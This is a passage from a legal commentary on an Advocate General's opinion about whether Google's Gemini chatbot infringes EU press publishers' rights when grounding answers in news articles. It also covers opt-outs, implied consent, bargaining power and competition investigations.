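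Neither figure fits easily with the eleven-word extract in *Infopaq*. The Court said that individual words are not protected, but that an author can show creativity through the choice, sequence and combination of words. It added that many short extracts might together let a reader reconstruct longer passages. That ruling concerned copyright, so an eleven-word extract could infringe a journalist's copyright and still be too short to infringe the publisher's right. Like Company can rely only on the publisher's right because it claims no copyright.

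The test is less clear about how much of the article an answer must replace. AFP's *IA* (2026), a news agency report, quotes a French version in which the answer relieves the reader "entirely" of the need to open the original. Suppose a chatbot copies 2,000 words of a 6,000-word investigation verbatim. That is far more than a very short extract, but the reader still needs the article for the rest. Read literally, the test would allow this, although Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive covers copying "in part". A court could avoid that result by asking whether the reader still needs the original for the part the chatbot copied.

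### One paragraph, three answers

Suppose a local newspaper publishes this paragraph about an invented town:

On Monday the council voted seven to four to scrap the Halvik ferry's €2 million subsidy, and the last boat will sail on 30 April. For eleven winters the ferry has crossed the sound half empty, with its café shut. "We are paying to move air," said the mayor, Olav Rem. The ferry's captain, Berit Aune, who learned the route from her father, heard the news on the radio while chipping ice off the deck.

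A user asks a chatbot what is happening to the ferry. It might report the bare facts:

> Halvik's council voted 7–4 on Monday to end the ferry's €2 million subsidy. The service will stop after 30 April.

This answer shares almost nothing with the article except names, numbers and dates, so it does not infringe, even though many users will not go on to read the article.

The chatbot might instead retell the story closely:

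> The ferry at Halvik has crossed mostly empty for eleven winters, with the café closed and Captain Berit Aune watching seabirds. On Monday the council voted seven to four to cancel the €2 million grant, so the final trip is on 30 April. Mayor Olav Rem complained that the town was paying to transport air. Aune, whose father taught her the route, heard the news on the radio while clearing ice from the deck.

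The retelling shares hardly any long runs of identical words with the article, but it opens with the same scene, makes the same contrast between birds and passengers, and ends with the captain on the icy deck. Anyone who had read the article would recognise it in the retelling, which leaves no need to read the original. Under Szpunar's test, this is probably a reproduction.

Near-verbatim text is the easiest case:

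> For eleven winters the Halvik ferry has crossed the sound half empty, its café closed and its captain, Berit Aune, counting gulls instead of passengers. On Monday the council pulled the plug, scrapping the €2 million subsidy by seven votes to four. The last boat will sail on 30 April. "We are paying to move air," said the mayor, Olav Rem. Aune, who learned the route from her father, heard the news on the radio while chipping ice off the deck.

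Changing "shut" to "closed" and joining two sentences does not affect whether the answer infringes here. If the chatbot had copied only the opening sentence, its answer would probably not infringe, because the user would still need the article to learn about the vote.

The difficult answers fall between the first two. A chatbot could begin with the closure, give the vote and the cost, then mention that few people had used the ferry for eleven years and that the captain's father had worked the route before her. The reader would learn nearly everything in the article. The order and wording would be new, but some details would be there only because the journalist noticed them and chose to include them. Because each detail is a fact, a court would probably treat the answer as non-infringing unless the journalist's selection as a whole was still recognisable.

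### When answers make an article available to the public

A single answer can be enough to infringe the reproduction right. Szpunar sets a further condition for the making available right. As a rule, a provider infringes that right when an article's expression is systematically recognisable in answers to questions about the article.

A chatbot's answer, unlike a film on a streaming service, does not exist until somebody asks for it, and the next person to ask may get different text. Systematic reuse would make the chatbot more like the streaming service. The article's expression is in practice available on request if nearly everyone who asks about the Halvik ferry gets the close retelling, but not if it appears in only one answer in a thousand.

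According to the contents list of his opinion, Szpunar examines whether the chatbot makes the publication accessible to a public, and whether it uses specific technical means or addresses a new public. A user who receives only facts has not gained access to anything the right protects, so the recognisability test is relevant here too.

In the Court's case law, a public is an indeterminate and fairly large number of people, who do not have to receive the work together. In *SGAE* (C-306/05), a 2006 case about televisions in hotel rooms, the Court took into account that new guests replace earlier ones. Chatbot users can form a public in the same way, even though each has a private conversation. The word "systematically" probably reflects this, because one person who received one answer would not be a public.

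The question about technical means and a new public comes from cases in which the work was already public. In *ITV Broadcasting* (C-607/11), a company streamed television channels over the internet to people who could already receive them by aerial. The Court ruled in 2013 that the company needed permission because it used a different technical means, whether or not it reached a new public. In *Svensson*, the linking website used the same technical means as the newspaper, so it would have needed permission only if it had reached a new public. It had not, because the newspaper's open pages were already addressed to every internet user.

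Google makes the same point about Like Company's articles. But a link sends the reader to the publisher's page and its advertisements, and it stops working if the publisher deletes the article. A chatbot that retells the article keeps the reader in the chat instead.

*Renckhoff* (C-161/17) is closer to that situation. A pupil at a German school downloaded a photograph of Córdoba from a publicly accessible travel website and used it in a presentation, which the school put on its own site. In 2018 the Court held that the school needed the photographer's permission. The photographer had considered only the travel website's visitors when allowing the picture to appear there, and would have lost control of it if others could repost it freely.

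Grounding is between the link and the school's copy. The chatbot fetches the text again for new questions, so deleting a page may eventually remove it from the answers, but the user never has to visit the publisher. Szpunar thinks chatbots can infringe this right even when the article is free to read, so he must accept either a specific technical means or a new public. *Renckhoff* offers good support for a new public. A company could also argue that generating a new answer with a language model is a different technical means from displaying a web page, though both reach the user over the internet.

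A provider has fewer defences under this right, because the text and data mining exception and the temporary copy exception cover only copying. But infringement is harder for a publisher to prove, because one striking answer is not enough. The publisher would have to ask the chatbot about the same article many times, in the ways ordinary users ask, and record how often the answers contained the article's expression.

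### How access and the answer combine

The table treats unlawful access and recognisable reuse as separate grounds for infringement.

| | The answer reports only facts | The answer recognisably reuses the expression and replaces the article |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawful access** | No infringement | The answer infringes the reproduction right. If such answers are systematic, the making available right is infringed as well. |
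| **Unlawful access** | The technical copy infringes, but the answer does not | The technical copy and the answer both infringe the reproduction right. If such answers are systematic, the making available right is infringed as well. |

### Is the standard workable?

The word "recognisable" does not specify who must do the recognising. In 2020, after *Pelham* returned to Germany, the Federal Court of Justice asked whether an average music listener would recognise the sample. Most chatbot users have never seen the article, so a court applying this test to text would have to imagine an average reader with the article and the answer side by side.

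The length of the original also makes infringement harder to judge. A forty-word report of a road accident contains little but facts, so any accurate answer will replace it, and there are few other ways to word those facts. A court should probably give such a report very little protection, or the publisher would control the news itself. An answer based on a long feature may resemble it recognisably but still be too short to replace it.

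A chatbot company needs to apply the test before it sends an answer. Software can easily detect copied sentences, but measuring whether a retelling follows an article's structure is harder. Some uncertainty is normal in copyright, where courts compare songs, novels and chairs without a formula, but a chatbot company faces the comparison millions of times a day. A cautious company could keep its answers short and limited to facts, which would satisfy the test in most cases.

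On the other half of the test, courts would do better to ask whether the answer offers an ordinary reader substantially what the article offers than whether it satisfied a particular user. Otherwise the result would depend arbitrarily on what each user wanted to know. Someone who wants only the date of the last ferry needs nothing more after any correct answer, while someone researching the captain's family may need the article even after the close retelling. Records of how many users clicked through to the article might be useful evidence, but they should not be decisive, since people also skip articles they would have needed.

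An answer is also more likely to infringe if the user asks the chatbot to retell an article paragraph by paragraph than if they ask a general question about ferries. A user can ask for the opening, then the next part, then the ending, and receive the whole article in pieces that are each too short to replace it. The remark in *Infopaq* about reconstructing longer passages from short extracts suggests that a court could consider the conversation as a whole.

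Publishers' more basic complaint is that a facts-only answer can keep readers away just as effectively as a close retelling. On Szpunar's test, they would have a claim only for the retelling. A Pew Research Center study of 900 US adults' browsing in March 2025 found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. The study covered search summaries, not the Gemini app, and did not separate factual summaries from close retellings. The two groups of searches may also have differed in other ways.

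At point 233, Szpunar takes the more hopeful view that chatbot answers may foster synergy with the press rather than substitute for it. This is plausible for some stories, since a short answer with a link may lead readers to an article they would not otherwise have found. But Schrepel objects that the opinion offers almost no evidence about traffic. Its only figure is a marketing website's statistic on searches that end without a click, which Szpunar notes Google disputes. Even if that synergy does not appear, the test still allows factual answers, because it depends on what the chatbot takes from an article, not on how much money the publisher loses.

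## Can a publisher refuse, and does an open page mean consent?

A publisher can stop companies from mining its articles by reserving its rights, and Szpunar accepts several ways of reserving them. He also rejects Google's argument that leaving articles open to everyone means consenting to a chatbot's use of them. But the reservation probably does not apply to grounding, and a publisher that blocks Google's bots altogether may lose its place in Google's search results.

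### How a publisher opts out of mining

Under Article 4(3) of the CDSM Directive, the mining exception does not apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner". For content that is publicly available online, the article gives machine-readable means as an example, but Recital 18 in the preamble treats them as the *only* appropriate means. The recital mentions metadata (information attached to a page or file) and a website's terms and conditions. The publisher does not have to give a reason or offer a licence.

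The usual tool is the robots.txt file, which website owners have used since the 1990s. A publisher that wants to stay in Google's search results but keep its articles out of Gemini can add two lines:

```
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

The first line names who the rule is for, and the second applies it to the whole website. Google introduced Google-Extended in September 2023. Google's ordinary bots still fetch the pages, because Google-Extended is not a separate bot. Google then checks the file to see how it may use the text.

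Cornelißen reports that Szpunar names robots.txt as a common way to reserve rights and also expressly accepts Google-Extended. In his view, even a clause in a website's terms of use may be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

On that test, the same sentence might fail in one year and succeed a few years later. In *Kneschke v LAION*, two German courts disagreed about a picture agency's ban written in ordinary English. The first court was inclined to accept the ban because modern AI can read ordinary English. The appeal court judged it by what software could do in 2021 and did not accept it.

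According to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, LAION argued for a stricter standard, under which software must be able to find, understand and classify a restriction automatically, without any risk of misinterpretation. Hardly any clause in ordinary language would meet it, since even lawyers misread terms of use. Szpunar's word "reliably" seems to allow some errors, but he leaves national courts to decide how many.

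Robots.txt is easier for software to read, but it usually addresses crawlers by name. In 2024 the Amsterdam District Court found that Dutch news publishers had not validly reserved their rights against HowardsHome, a news-monitoring company. The publishers' files excluded several well-known AI bots, including OpenAI's, but not the bot HowardsHome used. A publisher that adds just the two lines above has likewise refused only Google. It could exclude every bot, but that would also exclude search engines.

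A common signal would solve part of this problem, and Szpunar thinks uniform standards would be ideal and are on their way. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working group on a shared vocabulary for AI preferences. In November 2026, Cornelißen reported that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intended to respect a shared robots.txt signal against AI training. A small publisher could then refuse all three with one instruction instead of keeping a list of their bots.

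### How a publisher can check

A publisher cannot see whether a company has removed its articles from a dataset. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar refers to the AI Act on this point. Besides the copyright policy, Article 53 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training.

In its July 2025 template for these summaries, the European Commission asks developers who scrape the web to list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content they took. Smaller companies may list fewer. A national newspaper will probably be on such a list, but a regional site about Lake Balaton may well not be. Even a listed publisher can't tell from the list which articles the developer used, or whether the developer collected them before or after the publisher opted out.

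The summary is therefore more useful as a starting point for a lawsuit than as proof that a company respected an opt-out. It also covers only training, so a publisher cannot use it to find out which pages a chatbot retrieved to answer questions.

### Does an opt-out stop grounding?

A publisher probably cannot refuse through a reservation alone, because a reservation under Article 4(3) removes only the mining exception. Under Recital 18, a reservation should not affect other uses, and the temporary copy exception remains intact.

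A publisher's valid reservation of rights would make the copies used to ground an answer unlawful only if Google needs the text and data mining exception for them. Szpunar does not seem to rely on that exception for grounding, judging by the infringement test in the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

Article 4 treats lawful access and the absence of a reservation as separate conditions, which weakens any argument by a publisher that a bot accesses an article unlawfully simply by ignoring a reservation. If it did, the second condition would be unnecessary.

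Google may give publishers more control than the law requires. According to its 2025 guidance for website owners, Google-Extended covers both the training of Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini app. Cornelißen notes that the new shared signal covers only training. A publisher that relied on that signal alone would leave chatbots free to retrieve its future articles.

Google's tool has gaps too. Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, testified at an American antitrust trial in 2025 that the company's training opt-out covered only that laboratory's work. Google could still train AI products for its search engine on the opted-out pages, according to the Bloomberg report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Publisher Opt-Outs Affected Half of Google’s A.I. Training*. Google-Extended also has no effect on AI Overviews and AI Mode, which Google treats as part of search.

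### Does an open page mean consent?

Google argues that a publisher who leaves articles freely accessible implicitly agrees to let chatbots use them. The argument has some basis, since anyone who runs a news website knows that bots visit it, and most publishers welcome the ones that bring readers.

A 2010 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice is a useful precedent for Google. An artist had complained that Google's image search displayed small versions of pictures from her website. She had done nothing to keep bots out. The court held that Google could treat her conduct as consent, because someone who puts pictures online without technical protection has to expect the usual uses by image search engines.

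The EU Court of Justice has been more demanding. *Soulier and Doke* (C-301/15) concerned a French law that let a collecting society license digital editions of out-of-print books unless the author objected within six months. In 2016 the Court accepted that consent can be implicit, but only under strict conditions, including that authors actually know that someone else will use their work and how they can prevent it. The French law did not guarantee that every author would know this, so an author's silence did not count as consent.

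At point 227, Szpunar rejects Google's argument. According to Schrepel, he does so because Google's bots serve both search and the chatbot, so blocking them "may affect the display of the website concerned in search engines". A publisher that leaves its site open may therefore only want to appear in search results.

The German case fits this reasoning, because the artist's consent covered only the uses normally expected of an image search engine. A thumbnail in search results directs people to the artist's website. In the summer of 2023, few regional publishers can have expected a chatbot to retell their articles to people who would then have no reason to visit their sites.

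Google's best reply is Google-Extended, which lets a publisher refuse Gemini without blocking the bots. If a publisher knows about the tool and does not use it, its silence is stronger evidence of its wishes. But Google introduced the tool on 28 September 2023, more than three months into the period covered by Like Company's claim and two months after the dolphin article appeared. For the earlier months, Google can hardly rely on publishers' failure to refuse, because it had given them no simple way to do so.

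The argument is weak even for the later months, because under *Soulier and Doke* Google would have to show that Like Company knew about the use and the tool. Article 4(3) also counts against Google. It makes silence sufficient for mining on certain conditions, and the legislature would not have needed this special rule if silence were generally enough.

Szpunar's opinion of 19 November 2026 on the Belgian rules (*Streamz*, C-663/24) supports the same conclusion. If a service's reuse of a published article is a separate act, a publisher does not automatically consent to it by putting the article on its own website.

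The rejection of implied consent matters only when a chatbot's answer requires permission. A close retelling does, but an answer that reports only the facts in an open article does not.

### Why blocking Google's bots is costly

The choice a publisher faces depends on which of Google's controls it uses. The table shows how the main ones differ.

| Control | What the publisher refuses | Effect on ordinary search results |
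|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot, Google's main search crawler | All new crawling by that bot | Google may drop the page or show it without a description |
| Google-Extended | Training of Gemini models, and grounding in the Gemini app | None, according to Google |
| A "nosnippet" label on a page | Extracts in search results, and use of the page in AI Overviews and AI Mode | The page appears as a link without an extract |
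| Google's opt-out of June 2026 | Use in AI search features | Intended to leave ordinary results alone |

Google-Extended makes the conflict that Szpunar describes at point 227 less severe for the Gemini app. It lets a publisher refuse, and Google promises not to penalise the publisher in search. But the publisher has to trust Google, because its pages still reach Google's servers and nobody outside the company can easily see what happens to them. Google-Extended is also only an instruction and doesn't block access, so a publisher that wants the legal protection given to effective technical measures would probably have to block the bots.

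The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages signatories that run a search engine to make sure that opting out of training does not directly harm a website's indexing. This commitment is not a requirement, and it does not mention grounding.

### Are publishers in a strong bargaining position?

After describing the possible drawbacks of blocking at point 227, Szpunar writes at point 235 that his interpretation "leaves those publishers in a strong bargaining position vis-à-vis chatbot providers". He reasons that chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news accurately, so publishers who can withhold articles can also sell access to them. He uses this claim to support his view that his interpretation strikes a fair balance between the two sides.

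Schrepel considers this the weakest premise in the opinion. He counted 34 premises about the market in its 239 points and found that 18 of those premises had no source. He also examined decisions by the French, German, Spanish and British competition authorities and the European Commission, coding each for bargaining power, the link between search display and the use of content, and the remedy. He concludes that none of the five authorities has found that publishers can bargain effectively with Google.

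Schrepel's objection to point 235 rests on what each side can do if there is no deal, which economists call the outside option. Google "can wait", he writes, because if it loses one publisher, it can base Gemini's answers on another. A publisher can't wait, because blocking Google risks losing the search engine that brings it most of its readers.

The count of 18 unsourced premises does not show how much of the opinion depends on them. An Advocate General interprets legislation and does not conduct market inquiries. The rule that facts are free to use, for instance, comes from the directive's preamble and would stand even if Szpunar had never mentioned bargaining. Point 235 is more open to criticism because it uses a claim about economic power to argue that the result is fair.

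The two points do not strictly contradict each other, because point 235 is about chatbot providers in general, and most of them do not control the search engine that publishers depend on. A newspaper can block OpenAI's or Anthropic's bots without losing its place in Google's results. Szpunar's reasoning is plausible for those companies, especially if many newspapers refuse at the same time.

The conflict is real with Google. Google-Extended reduces it for the Gemini app, but only while Google offers the tool and respects it. A single publisher's refusal also does Google little harm when a dozen others have reported the same story. A publisher with an exclusive has more to sell, but usually only until rivals repeat the news.

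Point 235 has a further difficulty, unrelated to search. Szpunar's interpretation gives publishers two kinds of leverage, since they can withhold access and sue over recognisable answers. But a chatbot's answers depend much more on the facts in an article than on its wording, and once the chatbot has lawful access, it can give those facts away for free. The threat of a lawsuit may persuade a company to rewrite its answers more thoroughly, but it gives the company little reason to pay. In most cases a publisher's bargaining power therefore depends on whether it can afford to block access, which point 227 calls into question.

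### What happened when publishers refused

After Germany gave press publishers a right of their own in 2013, Google stopped showing extracts from publishers that would not license them for free. Axel Springer, one of Europe's largest newspaper groups, refused to give Google a free licence for four of its websites for about two weeks in 2014. Visits from Google's search engine fell by almost 40%, and from Google News by almost 80%. Springer then let Google show the extracts without payment.

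Much the same happened in France in 2019, when most publishers granted free licences after Google threatened to remove their extracts. In 2020 the French competition authority ordered Google to negotiate in good faith, because it thought Google had probably abused its dominant position. Google later made formal commitments about how it would negotiate, and in 2024 the authority fined it €250 million for breaking some of them.

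Part of that decision concerned Bard, the chatbot now called Gemini. The authority found that until at least 28 September 2023 publishers had no technical way to keep their content out of Bard without affecting how that content appeared elsewhere on Google. This finding is strong evidence against point 235 for the summer when the dolphin article appeared. It also shows that Google-Extended made a difference afterwards.

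Google has published some evidence of how much news is worth to it. For about two and a half months from late 2024, it removed European news publishers' pages from the search results of 1% of users in eight EU countries. The company reported no measurable change in its search advertising revenue. If that is right, Google would lose little by dropping those pages. However, the test measured search advertising, and a chatbot that could not answer questions about the news might still lose users. Google also ran the test itself, while it was negotiating with publishers over payment.

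However, in January 2025 Google agreed to pay the Associated Press for a feed of current news for Gemini, which confirms Szpunar's assumption that a chatbot provider may pay for reliable news. But the Associated Press is a news agency that earns most of its money by selling news to other organisations, so it depends much less on Google for readers than a website with advertisements does.

### The competition investigations

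In December 2025, the European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation into whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and creators, or gives itself privileged access to their content at the expense of rival AI developers (European Commission, *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*). One concern is that publishers could not refuse the use of their content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without losing visibility in search (Digital Watch, *Google faces scrutiny over AI use of online content*).

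Schrepel describes the Commission's investigation as covering the same conduct as the Hungarian case. That is slightly too strong, because the Commission's concerns about publishers focus on Google's search pages, whereas Szpunar's analysis is about the Gemini chatbot. But both involve the same dependence on Google's search engine, and the opinion could usefully have mentioned the investigation. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* quotes Google's response that the investigation risked stifling innovation in a highly competitive market.

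Britain went further in June 2026, when its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI search features without losing their place in conventional results. Howell (2026), in *Google Opt-Outs*, calls this the first antitrust measure to directly regulate how a dominant search engine uses generative AI with other people's content. According to Knowledge Hub Media's *Publishers Can Now Opt Out of Google AI Overviews*, publishers also get separate controls for grounding and training, so a newspaper could let Google cite its articles in AI answers but not train models on them.

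The British order applies the distinction that EU copyright law leaves unclear, but it has no force in Hungary and mainly covers search. When the CMA decided in October 2025 that Google's position in search justified special rules, it included AI Overviews and AI Mode but left out the Gemini assistant, which it said it would keep under review.

Google announced its own opt-out in June 2026, and publishers were not satisfied. Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* quotes Paul Bannister of Raptive, which sells advertising for independent websites. Bannister wants a guarantee that publishers can keep their content out of training, and a way to stop Google's AI from drawing on their sites when it generates answers. A switch that only controls where an AI answer appears would provide neither.

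The Commission then asked publishers whether Google's AI opt-out was useful. Their answers were due by 28 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*). The investigation was still open at the end of October, when five French publisher groups submitted a complaint with evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France on 22 July. Fines can reach 10% of Google's annual worldwide revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

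Competition law could thus give publishers the practical ability to refuse, which Szpunar assumes in point 235 that they already have, but it would not decide what they can charge for. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American think tank, points out that authorities are already using competition law to strengthen publishers' position while it remains uncertain whether grounding infringes copyright. If the Court of Justice follows Szpunar and holds that factual answers fall outside the publishers' right, a regulator that made Google pay for them would need another justification.

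### Does EU law give publishers a right to payment?

Article 15 gives publishers a right to authorise or forbid certain uses, but does not entitle them to a fixed payment. In principle a publisher earns money by selling permission, and Article 15(5) requires the publisher to give journalists an appropriate share of the revenue.

Several countries have added rules to help publishers negotiate. In Italy, online services must negotiate and supply the data needed to work out a fair price, and they may not make a publisher's content less visible in search results during the talks. This last rule addresses the threat that made Axel Springer give in. If the parties cannot agree, the communications regulator, AGCOM, can set the price.

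Meta challenged the Italian system in *Meta Platforms Ireland* (C-797/23). In his opinion of July 2025, Szpunar accepted AGCOM's powers as long as they were "limited to assistance" and left the parties free to contract, as quoted in The Star's *EU's top court adviser sides with Italy in Meta Platforms dispute* (2025). The Grand Chamber largely followed him in its binding judgment of 12 May 2026.

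Szpunar relied on it six months later in the Streamz case, in which subsidiaries of Google and Meta, among others, are challenging a Belgian law. According to the press release from the EU's Court of Justice, he thinks a member state may provide for negotiations supervised by a public authority. It may also require a service to give publishers the information needed to work out any payment, which the publishers must keep confidential. But a publisher must remain able to refuse the use or allow it for free, and both sides must remain free not to make a contract.

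A state can therefore help publishers bargain, but it cannot turn their right into a tax on chatbots. The duty to provide information may matter most to small publishers, because only Google knows how often Gemini has used their articles. Allowing free licences respects publishers' choice, but Google obtained most of its French licences that way in 2019, when publishers that refused would have lost their extracts in search results.

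These rules also depend on national law, so a Hungarian publisher cannot ask AGCOM to set its price. They apply only to uses that fall within the publishers' right, so on Szpunar's interpretation a publisher has nothing to license under the Italian or Belgian system when Gemini reports only the facts from an open page.

French publishers are also trying competition law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* that a press association asked the French competition authority in August 2026 to make Google pay for AI Overviews. The request followed a ruling against Meta in July. In a claim for abuse of a dominant position, the publishers would not have to show that each answer copied an article's form of expression, but they would have to prove that Google's terms were abusive.

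## Who is responsible, and does Like Company's own example pass the test?

A publisher that finds an infringing answer still has to show that Google is legally responsible for it, since Gemini generates answers only when a user types a request. Szpunar considers a chatbot provider responsible if such uses of press articles are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken appropriate measures to counter them credibly and effectively. The question may not arise for the dolphin article, because he thinks Gemini's answer does not appear to infringe.

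### User or provider?

If the law attributed the copying to the user, in most cases nobody would be liable. Article 15(1) exempts private or non-commercial uses by individual users, and Google could say it had only supplied a tool. The Hungarian court's fourth question, which mentions the user's instruction, raises this problem.

The Court dealt with a similar argument in *VCAST* (C-265/16), where Szpunar was also the Advocate General. A British company let people record Italian television programmes in the cloud. The customer chose a programme, and the company's system picked up the signal and made the recording. In 2017 the Court held that the private copying exception did not protect the company, because it also gave customers access to the programmes without the broadcasters' permission. Gemini works in much the same way when it grounds an answer, since the user names a subject and Google's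 software finds the text.

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court rejected OpenAI's argument that its users were responsible. The judges held OpenAI responsible because it had trained the models on the lyrics and operated them.

Google has a better argument if the user pastes a whole article into the chatbot and asks for a lightly altered version, because the user then supplies the protected text and decides what should happen to it. A request for a summary of an article on a named website is much closer to *VCAST*, because the user never handles the text.

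### The standard for platforms

The words "credibly and effectively" match a standard the Court set for online platforms in *YouTube and Cyando* (C-682/18 and C-683/18). In one of these two German cases, the music producer Frank Peterson sued over recordings of the singer Sarah Brightman that users had uploaded to YouTube. In the other, the publisher Elsevier sued the file-hosting company Cyando over medical textbooks.

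In 2021 the Grand Chamber held that a platform does not itself communicate its users' uploads to the public unless it does more than merely provide the platform. It gave several examples of a platform that does more:

- It knows that a specific file is illegal and fails to remove it promptly.
- It knows, or ought to know, that users generally share protected works illegally, and it fails to take the technological measures expected of a reasonably diligent operator.
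- It helps to select the illegal content, provides tools intended for illegal sharing, or knowingly promotes such sharing. A financial model that encourages users to share illegally can be evidence of this.

Szpunar's two situations look like a shorter version of this list. However, in the platform cases a user chose the recording and uploaded it, and the Court had to decide when YouTube shared responsibility for the user's act. No user uploads a chatbot's answer. Google's software selects the sources and its model writes the text, so the provider's role is closer to a newspaper's than to a video platform's. A newspaper that prints a plagiarised article generally infringes copyright even if its editors check their reporters' work carefully.

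In June 2026, a Munich court took that approach to false statements in Google's AI Overviews, treating the overviews as Google's own words and holding the company liable for them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). The ruling did not concern copyright, and a higher court may disagree. But it is hard to see why Google's answers should count as its own statements when they are false but not when they copy an article.

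The best reason for a more lenient standard is that a provider cannot read each answer before sending it. If every mistake made the provider liable, even a very careful company would infringe regularly. Enyo Law's *German Regional Court holds that Google is liable for answers* (2026) makes a similar point about false statements, arguing that with so many queries, even a very small percentage of faulty answers could expose a company to very large claims.

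A standard based on appropriate measures therefore makes sense for rare accidents and for users who deliberately provoke copying, but it is more lenient toward Google than the facts require when an ordinary question produces a close retelling.

Szpunar's test fits the technical copies least well. *YouTube and Cyando* was about communication to the public, but the EU Court of Justice's press release applies the test to acts of use in general, which seems to include reproduction. If Google's software gets past a paywall and copies an article onto Google's server, the user has no part in the copying and probably doesn't know about it. Normally, whoever makes an unlawful copy infringes, whatever precautions they took. But on a literal reading of the press release, Google might escape responsibility if its precautions were good and the bypass was a rare failure.

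### When is infringement part of the business model?

The first of Szpunar's two situations can be read broadly or narrowly. Any chatbot that uses grounding to report the news retrieves news articles and reuses them in its answers. If that were enough to make a provider responsible, every such provider would be responsible for every infringing answer, whatever measures it had taken.

On the narrower reading, the *infringing* use must be inherent. A service that advertised free access to paywalled newspapers would clearly meet this condition. A service designed to give subscribers close retellings of the morning's articles, so that they need not open them, probably would too. Gemini answers questions about cooking and tax as well as the news, and it can report the news by giving only facts, so infringement does not seem inherent in its business model. Under this reading, neither part of the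 test is redundant. It is also closer to *YouTube and Cyando*, where the Court was concerned with financial models that encourage illegal sharing.

### What counts as an appropriate measure?

The press release doesn't list appropriate measures or specify whether they must prevent unlawful access, infringing answers or both, or how often they may fail. The permitted failure rate matters a great deal at Google's scale. If a chatbot answered ten million questions about the news every day, a measure that prevented close retellings in 99.99% of answers would still let through a thousand infringing answers a day.

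Some examples appear in other sources but not in the press release. In *YouTube and Cyando*, the Court noted that YouTube had a button for reporting illegal videos and software that helped rightholders identify their works. Google has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits companies to "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards against infringing output and to a contact point for complaints. The commitment on output concerns material the model was trained on, not pages it retrieves. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* presents the opinion as a signal that developers should prevent their systems from reproducing news articles.

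A filter on answers is the most obvious way to do that. Google's developer documentation lists "recitation" among the reasons Gemini may stop generating text, which suggests that Google already checks for some copying. Such a filter can catch long runs of identical words fairly easily, but it might well miss the close retelling of the Halvik ferry story.

Complaints are less useful against a chatbot than against a video platform. When a publisher reports a video, YouTube can delete it for everyone. A chatbot's answer has no permanent file to delete, so Google would have to stop retrieving the article or instruct the system to treat it more carefully. Before complaining, the publisher would also have to learn about answers that only their recipients have seen.

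It is also doubtful whether an opt-out such as Google-Extended should be enough. It prevents infringing answers only for the publishers that use it. If offering one relieved Google of responsibility towards all other publishers, they would in effect lose their claim by staying silent, although Szpunar rejects the argument that silence is consent. An opt-out can reasonably count as one measure among several, but it should not replace efforts to stop the answers from infringing.

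### Applying the test to the dolphin answer

Anyone could open the dolphin article, so Like Company's claim depends on whether Gemini's answer recognisably reused its expression and replaced it.

The invented passages about the pool and its critics cannot reproduce the article, since Like Company never published them. But if a chatbot copied ten paragraphs of an article and made up an eleventh, the ten would still infringe. A court should therefore set the invented passages aside and compare the rest of the answer with the article.

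What remains here seems to be mainly the fact that Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The user's request had already named the singer, the plan and the website. Gemini could have repeated all this without taking any phrase from the article.

It is harder to say whether the answer replaced the article. A user who believed in the 25-metre pool might have felt well informed and never visited balatonkornyeke.hu, so the publisher could have lost a reader. But anyone who wanted to know what the article said still had to read it. An inaccurate summary may also harm a publisher's reputation by attributing made-up claims to its journalists. That complaint is about false statements, as in the Munich case on AI Overviews, and the press publishers' right is a poor remedy for it.

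The wording of the request helps Google too. A chatbot is more likely to follow an article closely when a user names it and asks for a summary than when a user asks generally about dolphins in Hungary. If even the request for a summary produced little or none of the article's expression, the example is weak evidence that ordinary questions would produce more.

Szpunar's guidance that the example does not appear to meet the test is therefore convincing on the reported facts. Schrepel reports that Szpunar also says, at point 238, that Google seems to have put appropriate measures in place. This remark is harder to assess, because an Advocate General does not hear witnesses or appoint technical experts. The claim also goes back to June 2023, when at least one of Google's present measures, Google-Extended, did not yet exist.

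### What the Hungarian court still has to find

The Hungarian court still has to establish the facts, and some of the gaps in its referral concern the dolphin answer itself.

| What the court has to establish | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Whether Gemini retrieved the article | The date of the request, the version of the chatbot and any record of the pages it used |
| Whether the website effectively blocked bots | The website's settings and server records from 2023 and 2024 |
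| Whether the answer reused the article's expression | The complete article and answer, compared in Hungarian |
| Whether such reuse was systematic | A large sample of answers to ordinary questions about the publisher's articles |
| Whether Google had appropriate measures at the time | Google's records of its filters, tests and responses to complaints |

Retrieval may be the hardest of these to prove. Szpunar presumes that Gemini used Like Company's articles, but the invented pool is some evidence that the model never received the text of this article. Retrieval becomes much more likely if the answer contains correct details that were in the article but not in the request. The date of the request also matters, but Rijo reports only that it came after publication.

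Repeating the request today would prove little, because Google has changed both Gemini and its search engine since 2023, and a search for Kozsó's dolphins may now find articles about the lawsuit. The court would need Google's records from the time, if Google kept them. Like Company's records could also help. A visit from one of Google's bots shortly before the answer would suggest that Google fetched the page live. Even without such a visit, Google could have retrieved the page from its search index.

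If Like Company typed the request itself, as Bonadio and colleagues write, the answer should still have some value as evidence. Rightholders often make test purchases to find out what a seller supplies. But a test only shows what the chatbot can produce, so the publisher would still need evidence of what ordinary users receive.

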